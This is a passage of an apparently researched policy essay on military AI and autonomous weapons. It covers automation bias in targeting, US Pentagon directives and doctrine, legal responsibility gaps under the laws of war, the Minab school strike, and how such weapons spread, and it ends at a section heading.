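People other than busy officers also defer to software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

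How much participants relied on the AI depended on how much they knew about it. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for trained crews. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that troops must learn to recognise when they shouldn't defer to a machine. He is probably right, but Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that if an army offers only an hour of introductory training, its soldiers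 could end up trusting the machine more than if they had received none.

In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images and asked them to judge whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, then decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. This shows that people will give up a fairly good judgement for worthless advice. But participants could not look at the images again, as an officer with enough time could, and they might reasonably have supposed that the robot had seen more than they had.

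Deference is also hard for the officer to notice. If a list is 90% correct, an officer who approves every name without reading it will be right nine times out of ten. An army could detect this by counting rejections. If the software is wrong about 10% of the time and officers reject only 1% of its proposals, they must be missing at least nine in every ten errors. The army could also add known mistakes to the list, as airports test their screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

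Software can also check people's decisions. Several targeting experts have suggested comparing proposed targets with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The report also mentions a strike on a school next to a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children and that the Pentagon was investigating. A program that can only flag targets for review is less dangerous than one that proposes people to kill, because a wrong flag usually just causes a delay. It could still do harm if officers came to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target was lawful.

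### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" because a person can be present in the procedure without controlling anything. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will which holds that people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. From this theory they derived two conditions for human control of a machine.

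The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. If the reason for an attack is that a vehicle carries soldiers, the weapon should behave differently when the vehicle carries a family. A weapon that responds only to the vehicle's shape fails this condition wherever families drive similar vehicles, though it may meet it elsewhere.

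The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may justifiably hold them to account for its effects. An operator who presses a button without knowing how the software picks its targets does not qualify as that person.

On this account, a person can control an attack without approving it. A ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles may meet both conditions if it reliably distinguishes missiles from airliners and the captain understands when it fails. An officer who approves every attack may nevertheless lack meaningful control. Lavender, as the officers described it, is a fairly clear failure of tracking, because it put people on the list for having the same name as a militant. It is less clear whether tracing also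 failed, since the officer with 20 seconds hardly meets the condition, but a commander who knew about the 10% error rate and allowed the lists to be used might. Meeting the condition would not settle whether the commander was legally responsible.

The two conditions are more useful for finding faults in a weapon than for certifying one. They don't specify how reliably a system must respond to the relevant facts, and no weapon or soldier responds to all of them. A weapon that carried out a commander's plan to kill civilians would also follow the commander's reasons closely, so the law has to settle which reasons count. The conditions are still better than asking only whether somebody pressed a button, because they direct attention to what the system responds to and what its users understand.

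### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy uses a different phrase. Engineers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording dates from the original directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Paul Scharre, who later warned of flash wars, led the group that drafted that directive, according to the introduction to Scharre's *Noteworthy* (2023), a guide to the revised text.

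The 2023 revision kept the phrase and again left it undefined, as the Arms Control Association observed. Human Rights Watch added that neither version specifies who decides what level is appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials defend the vagueness by arguing that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. They take judgement to mean that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that someone must control it manually.

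There is a good reason for this flexibility, since a rule that a person must approve every shot would disable a ship's missile defences. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions would also permit those defences, so the need for flexibility alone does not justify the Pentagon leaving out a minimum standard. The American wording is also weaker because it governs a weapon's design, which must *allow* people to exercise judgement. The design still complies if a commander then spends 20 seconds on each attack, though the directive separately requires commanders and operators to act with appropriate care and follow the laws of war.

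The detailed rules are stricter than the phrase. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see from them which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. The relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology. Together, these rules cover a good part of both tracking and tracing.

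A new autonomous weapon normally also needs approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The weapon must go through both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment are substantial enough to go beyond the original approval. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

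The directive does not require a human in the loop or ban any weapons. Horowitz, who oversaw the revision as a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He called the revision "not a major policy change". The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a working group to oversee the process and a flowchart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs senior review.

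The review also does not cover the problem that the officers described in Gaza. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, and the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. A program that only recommends targets to officers, who then approve them and send a bomber, could therefore go into use without any of these senior approvals. Outsiders can't tell how well the review works for the weapons it does cover, because the Pentagon has disclosed very little about which ones it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

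### New doctrine and an order to rewrite the directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on targeting, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg obtained it and reported in June that a new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

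The doctrine also warns commanders not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight, and they remain responsible for obeying the laws of war. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The doctrine does not legalise anything new, because the directive already allowed autonomous weapons that pass the review. It matters more as a sign of what American planners now expect to become normal.

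The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement about the present can be true alongside the new chapter, which describes the future. The Pentagon did not explain which decisions count as critical. The statement also covers only AI, while older automated weapons, such as ships' close-in guns, already select and fire at targets by themselves.

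On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not repeat the requirement for human judgement over the use of force. Its accountability section mainly covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which an operator on the loop could satisfy without approving any attacks.

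The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned clients that the rewrite could change the directive radically. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested instead that the Pentagon might relax its thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems but keep a human in the loop for lethal ones. That suggestion is too reassuring, because the existing directive doesn't require a human in the loop for lethal systems.

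Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, argued in his letter to Hegseth that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American bases (Gallego, 2026). An enemy might provoke such an accident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon, hoping that the host country would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including cases caused by software that only recommends targets, and requested answers by 26 June.

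Some members of Congress do not want to rely on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill also mentions human judgement but does not define it. The reporting rule might be the more valuable part, since it would give outsiders some evidence of how often the weapons go wrong.

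The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security wrote about it, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. It may have finished a version without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. If it has not finished one, the 2023 text still applies. Preparations for using the weapons are going ahead in the meantime. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

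### What the auditors found

The GAO's report of 14 October 2026 gives a rare view of how Pentagon teams apply the existing guidance on "Responsible AI", a set of principles and six tenets that include testing and continuous monitoring. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its plan for putting Responsible AI into practice, but the memo that set out the tenets is not binding.

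The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, including tools that recognise targets and help commanders make decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service.

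Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are among the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. Some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Finding risks is partly a good sign, because a team that has found none may not have looked. The three who didn't know about monitoring are harder to excuse, because without it operators would keep approving the software's proposals based on old tests.

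The Pentagon had authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI division, which is meant to help these teams, but had filled only three by February 2026, or one person for every 126 uses of AI. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were incomplete, according to Military Times. The council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told the auditors that they had difficulties during that time that more cooperation could have eased.

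In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". A strategy issued the same month redefined Responsible AI to include using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to deal with the staff shortage and give the council a proper charter, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Its officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised.

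## Who can be held responsible under the laws of war?

An army sends a loitering munition over a wooded valley to attack enemy infantry. A captain has approved a one-hour mission. A sergeant has programmed the munition with the area to search and a target profile that matches people carrying rifles near military vehicles. After 40 minutes, twelve enemy soldiers climb out of a trench with their rifles slung on their backs and their hands up, and one of them waves a white shirt. Jamming has cut the radio link, so nobody in the sergeant's unit sees them. The software matches them to the profile, and the munition dives and kills eight.

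Although this case is invented, Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, does prohibit attacking people who surrender. It protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or *should* recognise in the circumstances, as surrendering. The army might reply that nobody was there to recognise the surrender. Artillery crews can't see a white shirt either, and the law doesn't ban artillery for that reason. But the army chose a weapon that searches for individual people and assigned nobody to watch them. In 1991, Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island managed to surrender to an American reconnaissance drone because its operators were watching the video.

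Suppose, then, that the eight deaths were unlawful. That still doesn't give a court anyone to convict.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used nearly the same case in *Killer Robots* (2007). An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. He argued that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise the side doing the killing treats its enemies as if their deaths didn't need to be justified to anyone.

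Sparrow then considered who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes choose badly, and if it learns from experience, they can't predict what it will do. The commander ordered the mission but didn't choose the target, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less the order explains what happened. The machine chose the target, but punishing it is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using the weapon is unethical if it would be unfair to blame any of them. He compared such machines to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commanders' control but are not mature enough to be held responsible.

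Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. The gap arises when a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Sparrow was thinking of far more sophisticated machines than the munition in the valley, which only compares sensor readings with a profile that people gave it. His argument is weaker for such a weapon because the captain's choices explain much more of what it does.

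Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made the legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015) and restated it in a 2016 report. They argue that criminal law would usually fail to hold anyone involved responsible, and that civil law, under which victims sue for compensation, would do little better. Their argument requires only that people sometimes fail to foresee what the machine does, not that the machine has reasons of its own.

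### The operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to kill a soldier who has surrendered. Article 30 normally requires the prosecution to prove intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the death or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events", and must also have known the facts that protected the victim.

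The sergeant knew none of those facts. If the video link had been working and he had seen the white shirt in time to stop the munition but let it dive anyway, the prosecution would have a case. He would also be guilty of a crime if he had launched the munition to kill prisoners. But he sent an army-approved weapon against what he believed were enemy troops in a trench, and that is lawful.

Suppose tests have shown that one attack in 200 hits people who are surrendering, and a general plans 1,000 attacks. A sergeant can truthfully say that any one attack will very probably be lawful, but the general should expect about five unlawful ones, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. Knowing that some surrendering soldiers will die in the ordinary course of events is not, by itself, treated in law as intent to kill them. The same is true for a general who orders a long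 bombing campaign knowing that some bombs will hit the wrong people. The legal test is whether the army took feasible precautions in each attack. Deaths can therefore be predictable in total even though nobody had criminal intent for any of them.

### The commander

The captain approved the mission but knew no more than the sergeant about the twelve soldiers, so a charge of direct responsibility fails for the same reason. However, the law has a second basis for holding commanders responsible, which doesn't require them to have intended the crime.

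Under this doctrine, called command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to deal with crimes by the people under them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets these conditions for a military commander:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to.
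- The commander didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop it, or to refer it for investigation.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Additional Protocol I has a similar rule. Article 86 covers superiors who had information that should have led them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and who failed to take all feasible measures against it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to stop and report them.

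Both treaties assume that a subordinate has done something wrong. A munition, like a rifle, isn't a member of the captain's forces, and it can't commit a crime because it has no intent. Human Rights Watch adds that even if a court extended the doctrine to machines, the commander might lack the technical knowledge to foresee the attack, might be unable to stop it after communications failed, and could not punish the machine afterwards.

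Oddly, this means the law requires more care from officers in supervising soldiers than in using machines that replace them, at least where the punishment is for a war crime. If the captain had sent a patrol that was known to shoot prisoners, and it had shot these eight, the captain could be guilty under Article 28 because a commander "should have known". If the captain sends a munition with an equally bad record, Article 28 doesn't apply and the prosecution has to prove intent.

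Command responsibility still applies to the captain's superiors. If the captain saw the surrender and let the attack go ahead, the captain committed a crime, and a colonel who knew about such conduct and ignored it may be guilty too. Repeated incidents also weaken the captain's own defense, because an officer may honestly be surprised the first time a munition kills surrendering soldiers but is less likely to be believed the third time.

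Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that "the commander remains accountable" and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. The new American targeting doctrine also makes commanders accountable. Commanders do have a duty to keep an attack lawful, but an attack can go wrong without the commander having committed a war crime.

### The programmer and the manufacturer

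The programmers never meant the munition to kill people who were surrendering. The Rome Statute also covers people who help with a crime, but under Article 25 they must generally act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who deliberately designed the profile to include people with raised hands might meet that test, but one who forgot about raised hands would not. Many people also share the work, and some may have left before the war began. One team writes the recognition software, another collects the images, and soldiers at the front supply new data for retraining. A university researcher who published the recognition method years earlier has an even weaker connection to the crime.

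The families could try to sue the manufacturer instead. If it is American, it will probably rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned, and his father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

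The third condition gives the manufacturer a reason to report faults. In the valley example, warning the defence ministry in writing that the munition can't recognise surrender would help protect the company. It would also make it much harder for the officials who received the warning to claim they hadn't known. Contractor immunity can therefore shift responsibility towards the government, which may be where it belongs, but only if somebody can then hold the government to account.

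Foreign victims face another barrier in American courts, because American law bars suits over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims under this rule and extended its protection to the companies. Human Rights Watch adds that such lawsuits are slow and expensive and need technical experts, and that it is hard to prove a weapon was defective when it was designed to choose its own targets.

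### The state

A state is easier to hold responsible than a person, because international law doesn't generally require proof that the state intended harm. Claimants must show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an obligation. Showing that the conduct was the state's is simple here, since under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do. This still applies when the weapon is autonomous, because soldiers launched it.

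The second part may be harder. If a state has promised not to attack people who are recognisably surrendering, the eight deaths look like a breach. But many duties in the laws of war, including the duty to verify targets, require only feasible care. A state that tested its munition thoroughly and used it in a suitable place could argue that it had done what the law required and that the deaths were an accident.

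Even when a breach is clear, there may be no court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can rule only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and one state's courts will usually refuse to judge what another state's army did in war. In 1989, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner. They settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the shootdown, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims without admitting liability. The case shows that a state can be made to pay for a mistake involving an automated system, but the families had to rely on their government to pursue the claim, and nobody was convicted.

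### Reviewing the munition beforehand

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins with "study", so it can apply while a weapon is still a research project. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

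A good review of the munition would have covered what it does when people surrender. If the reviewers found that it attacks them, they could have rejected it, limited it to vehicles, or required a working video link whenever the targets were people. Unlike a trial afterwards, any of these steps might have saved the eight soldiers.

Article 36 leaves the legal review of a weapon to the state that wants it. No outside body checks the result, states need not publish it, and only a minority are known to carry out such reviews systematically. A review can also go out of date when developers retrain the software. The ten-day deadline in Hegseth's counter-drone memo may be enough for a familiar gun with a new mount, but lawyers probably could not examine a new recognition model in that time unless engineers had already tested it properly.

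A state that skips the review breaks the protocol, but this doesn't make the official who skipped it a war criminal. After a wrongful death, the review is mainly useful as evidence of what the army knew about the munition before the captain approved the mission.

### Do the replies close the gap?

The lawyer Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that a person may be responsible for an autonomous weapon's attacks without controlling each one, because somebody decides to use it. On this view, if commanders can predict what a weapon will do, they are responsible for the results, as they are with artillery. If they can't, launching it among people the law protects is reckless, and they are responsible for that recklessness.

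This reply works for many cases, and probably for most of the weapons now in service. A captain who sends a munition that can't recognise surrender against troops who are about to give up has made a bad choice and can clearly be blamed for it. The dilemma leaves out a weapon that seemed predictable after good tests and then did something nobody expected. Holding the captain responsible for that as well would give the victims' families somebody to blame, but Sparrow's objection was that this would be unfair, and the reply doesn't answer it.

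Another reply is that governments could make recklessness a war crime. Someone is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it without good reason, and negligent if they should have noticed the risk but didn't. International judges have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of a war crime. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it could be, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read Article 30 of the court's statute as excluding recklessness. National law can be stricter. For example, negligent homicide and dereliction of duty are already crimes under American military law.

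The table shows how much difference this would make for the captain in the valley.

| What the captain knew | If the law requires intent | If recklessness is enough | If negligence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldiers were surrendering, and there was time to stop the attack | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The munition can't recognise surrender, and the enemy was close to giving up | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
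| Neither of these, because the captain hadn't read the test report | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| The tests were thorough and had found no such fault | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Criminalising recklessness would close the gap in the second row, which may be the most important because it covers officers who know about a fault and take the risk. It would do little about the third row, and could even give officers a reason not to read test reports. A negligence standard would remove that incentive, but many lawyers would hesitate to call someone a war criminal for carelessness.

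Nothing in the table covers the case in the last row, and perhaps nothing should. If a truck's brakes fail despite proper maintenance and it kills a pedestrian, most of us accept that it was an accident. The munition is different because an army could choose to field many weapons whose behaviour is hard to predict, and then describe each death as an accident. In that case, any search for fault should focus on the decision to field them, including the role of the officials who approved the review.

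Defenders of the weapons also point out that people who kill unlawfully in ordinary wars are seldom punished. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, and said the attack wasn't a war crime because the crew hadn't known the building was a hospital. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that if machines reduce harm on the battlefield, it would be a mistake to give that up just to always have a person to hold accountable.

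Anderson and Waxman leave the gap open but argue that it matters less than it seems, because the alternative is worse than people imagine. That is a fair criticism of anyone who compares autonomous weapons with a world where courts convict every guilty soldier. But even a small chance of conviction gives a soldier some reason to be careful. Human Rights Watch also argues that accountability does more than deter, since it recognises the victims as people who were wronged. And Anderson and Waxman's argument depends on the machines reducing harm, but nobody has yet published a fair comparison to test this.

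### War torts, logs and a named commander

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that international law should rely less on criminal liability. In national law, a tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. A court can order a factory to compensate its neighbours, for example, without finding anyone there guilty of a crime. Crootof would make states similarly liable when their autonomous weapons seriously violate the laws of war, and victims would not have to prove that any person was at fault.

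In the valley case, the families would only have to show that the munition belonged to the other side and killed the soldiers while they were surrendering. The captain's state of mind and the quality of the tests would not matter. This would cover the last row of the table, which criminal law can't.

Governments have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state is absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. But any state may one day be the victim of a falling satellite, while an army that expects to do most of the killing has less to gain from a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch finds it hard to imagine many governments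 agreeing to compensation without fault, and says that payment alone would not assign blame.

The amount of compensation would also matter. If a better sensor costs $20 million and would prevent 50 wrongful deaths, a state that owes $100,000 for each death would avoid only $5 million in compensation by buying it. At $1 million for each death, it would avoid $50 million. Liability without fault could make weapons safer, but if the amount were low, it would mostly let a rich state pay for its mistakes and carry on. Even if war torts closed the gap in compensation, the gap in blame would remain.

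Logs would make every other form of accountability easier. A useful log would include the software version, the target profile, the limits on area and time, the sensor data before each attack, and the name of whoever activated the weapon. An investigator could use it to see whether the white shirt was visible to the munition's camera. But a log from software that uses machine learning may show a 94% match without showing why the software produced it. A munition that destroys itself also destroys its memory unless it sends the data back first, and the jamming in the valley would prevent it from doing so. The army whose conduct is in question would also normally hold the log.

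Naming one responsible commander for each mission would help with the problem of work being divided among so many people. Before the mission, the commander would sign for the target profile, the area and the duration, and confirm having read the test results and known faults. The captain who hadn't read the report would then have to read it or lie about having read it. Reading it would move the captain from the third row of the table to the second, where a recklessness law could apply.

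Holding one person responsible can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer who has to sign 50 missions in one morning would be such a person. The signature means something only if the officer has the time and information to judge the mission and can refuse it without being punished. It would also make sense to hold somebody more senior responsible for the decision to field the weapon, because the officer who signs the missions can't fix its software.

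### The school in Minab

In the worst recent American case, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. No autonomous weapon was involved. People chose the target, and the missiles flew where they were sent, but planners used AI-enabled software, and responsibility was spread over many people and databases.

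The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who took part in its internal investigation. They told Bloomberg that the military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed that walls had separated it from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst had noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The New York Times had earlier found that targeting officials used images about seven years old, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

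AI's role is less certain than many headlines suggest. Planners entered the site into Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. The officials said some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected that. Their account does not show that the AI misidentified the building, which people had misclassified years earlier. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

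The officials also described other causes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time for checks. Hegseth had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school site, though the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

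In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further than the officials and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. In its view, American forces were reckless because they attacked while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission said they had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg put more weight on the outdated listing. Both explanations may be true, but it is impossible to tell how they are related without the Pentagon's report.

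President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but the mission didn't allege that anyone had. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that after the finding, a White House spokeswoman said Iran was the only party in the conflict that had committed war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, and even if the court had jurisdiction, its judges' reading of Article 30 would make a case based on recklessness difficult.

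That leaves the United States to investigate itself. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) called for it to investigate the attack as a war crime. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened its investigation that month and interviewed service members involved, and that members of Congress demanded the results in July. By September, officials said the report had been almost complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December, after the elections.

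In November, Representative Thomas Massie also tried to hold Hegseth personally responsible, introducing an impeachment resolution that blamed him for the deaths at the school, among other things. It fell eight votes short of reaching the House floor, according to Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026), which predicts that Democrats will try again when they take control of the House in January. Conviction would need two-thirds of the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats. Impeachment can remove an official whom no court would convict, but it depends on how many seats each party holds and applies only to officials at the top of a long chain of people.

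So far, the strike in Minab supports those who say that attacks planned by people also go unpunished. Investigators appear to have found out a good deal about who knew what, but the government holds their report and has not released it. That is the obstacle, rather than an unforeseeable choice by a machine, and better logs would not remove it. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon said in October that the investigation was still going on, and the 30 days would not begin until it ends.

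## Would the weapons spread, make war more likely or distort AI research?

Who ends up owning autonomous weapons matters as well as how well they work, because members of Congress can demand a report from the Pentagon about a school it bombed, but nobody can demand one from a drug gang. The signatories of the 2015 open letter expected terrorists and warlords to get the weapons on the black market. In November 2026, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, told NPR that some are already "easy to purchase or even to create", including for criminal groups, according to Alabama Public Radio. She is hardly neutral, but readers can check her claim against what the parts cost and who has used the weapons so far.

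### Why the weapons are hard to keep scarce

An autonomous weapon needs a vehicle, a sensor, a small computer, an explosive and software that recognises targets. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that the software spreads easily. Many of the methods come from work on self-driving cars and other civilian machines, and most of the code is free to download. Fitting it to a weapon takes skilled work, but many ordinary companies employ people who could do it.

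Controlling chips wouldn't help much either. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but those chips mostly go into data centres. A drone has to carry its computer and power it from a battery, so it uses a much smaller one. Shield AI's V-BAT, an American drone that can fly in swarms, needs a module that performs about 100 trillion operations a second, well below the export threshold. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, tracks its targets with a small computer from the American company Nvidia.

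Good training data may be harder to get than software. A hobbyist can download software that finds people or cars, but not thousands of labelled images of a particular radar under camouflage nets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality of military data to limit how well the weapons work. A shortage of good data would protect armies better than it would protect civilians, because an attacker who doesn't care which people die needs only software that detects people.

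### One person and a million drones

Stuart Russell thinks the greatest danger comes from removing the operator. In Issues in Science and Technology, he imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill someone at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them.

If people had to fly these drones, with at least three people per strike as in Ukraine, 10,000 simultaneous strikes would require at least 30,000 people. Autonomous drones need nobody to fly them, so a small group could launch them all. Russell calls them "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". By "selective" he means that an attacker could target, for example, all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city or the members of one religious group. The attack would leave the buildings standing and create no radioactive crater. It could grow from ten deaths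 to 100,000 without crossing any obvious line at which other governments would feel compelled to act.

Russell says a weapon that works 80% of the time is reliable enough for an army, which could send three instead of one. If the three failed independently, at least one would succeed 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). In practice, drones with the same software would often fail for the same reason, such as a closed door.

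Russell admits that the scenario is speculative. A drone that small could fly for only a few minutes, so somebody would have to bring the container close to the victims, and a million drones would need a lot of charging and launching equipment. Software also can't reliably tell a person's religion from a camera image, though an attacker might accept the errors. But the argument holds with far fewer drones, because a thousand that worked 80% of the time could kill more people than almost any terrorist attack in history.

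### How many drones there are, and what they cost

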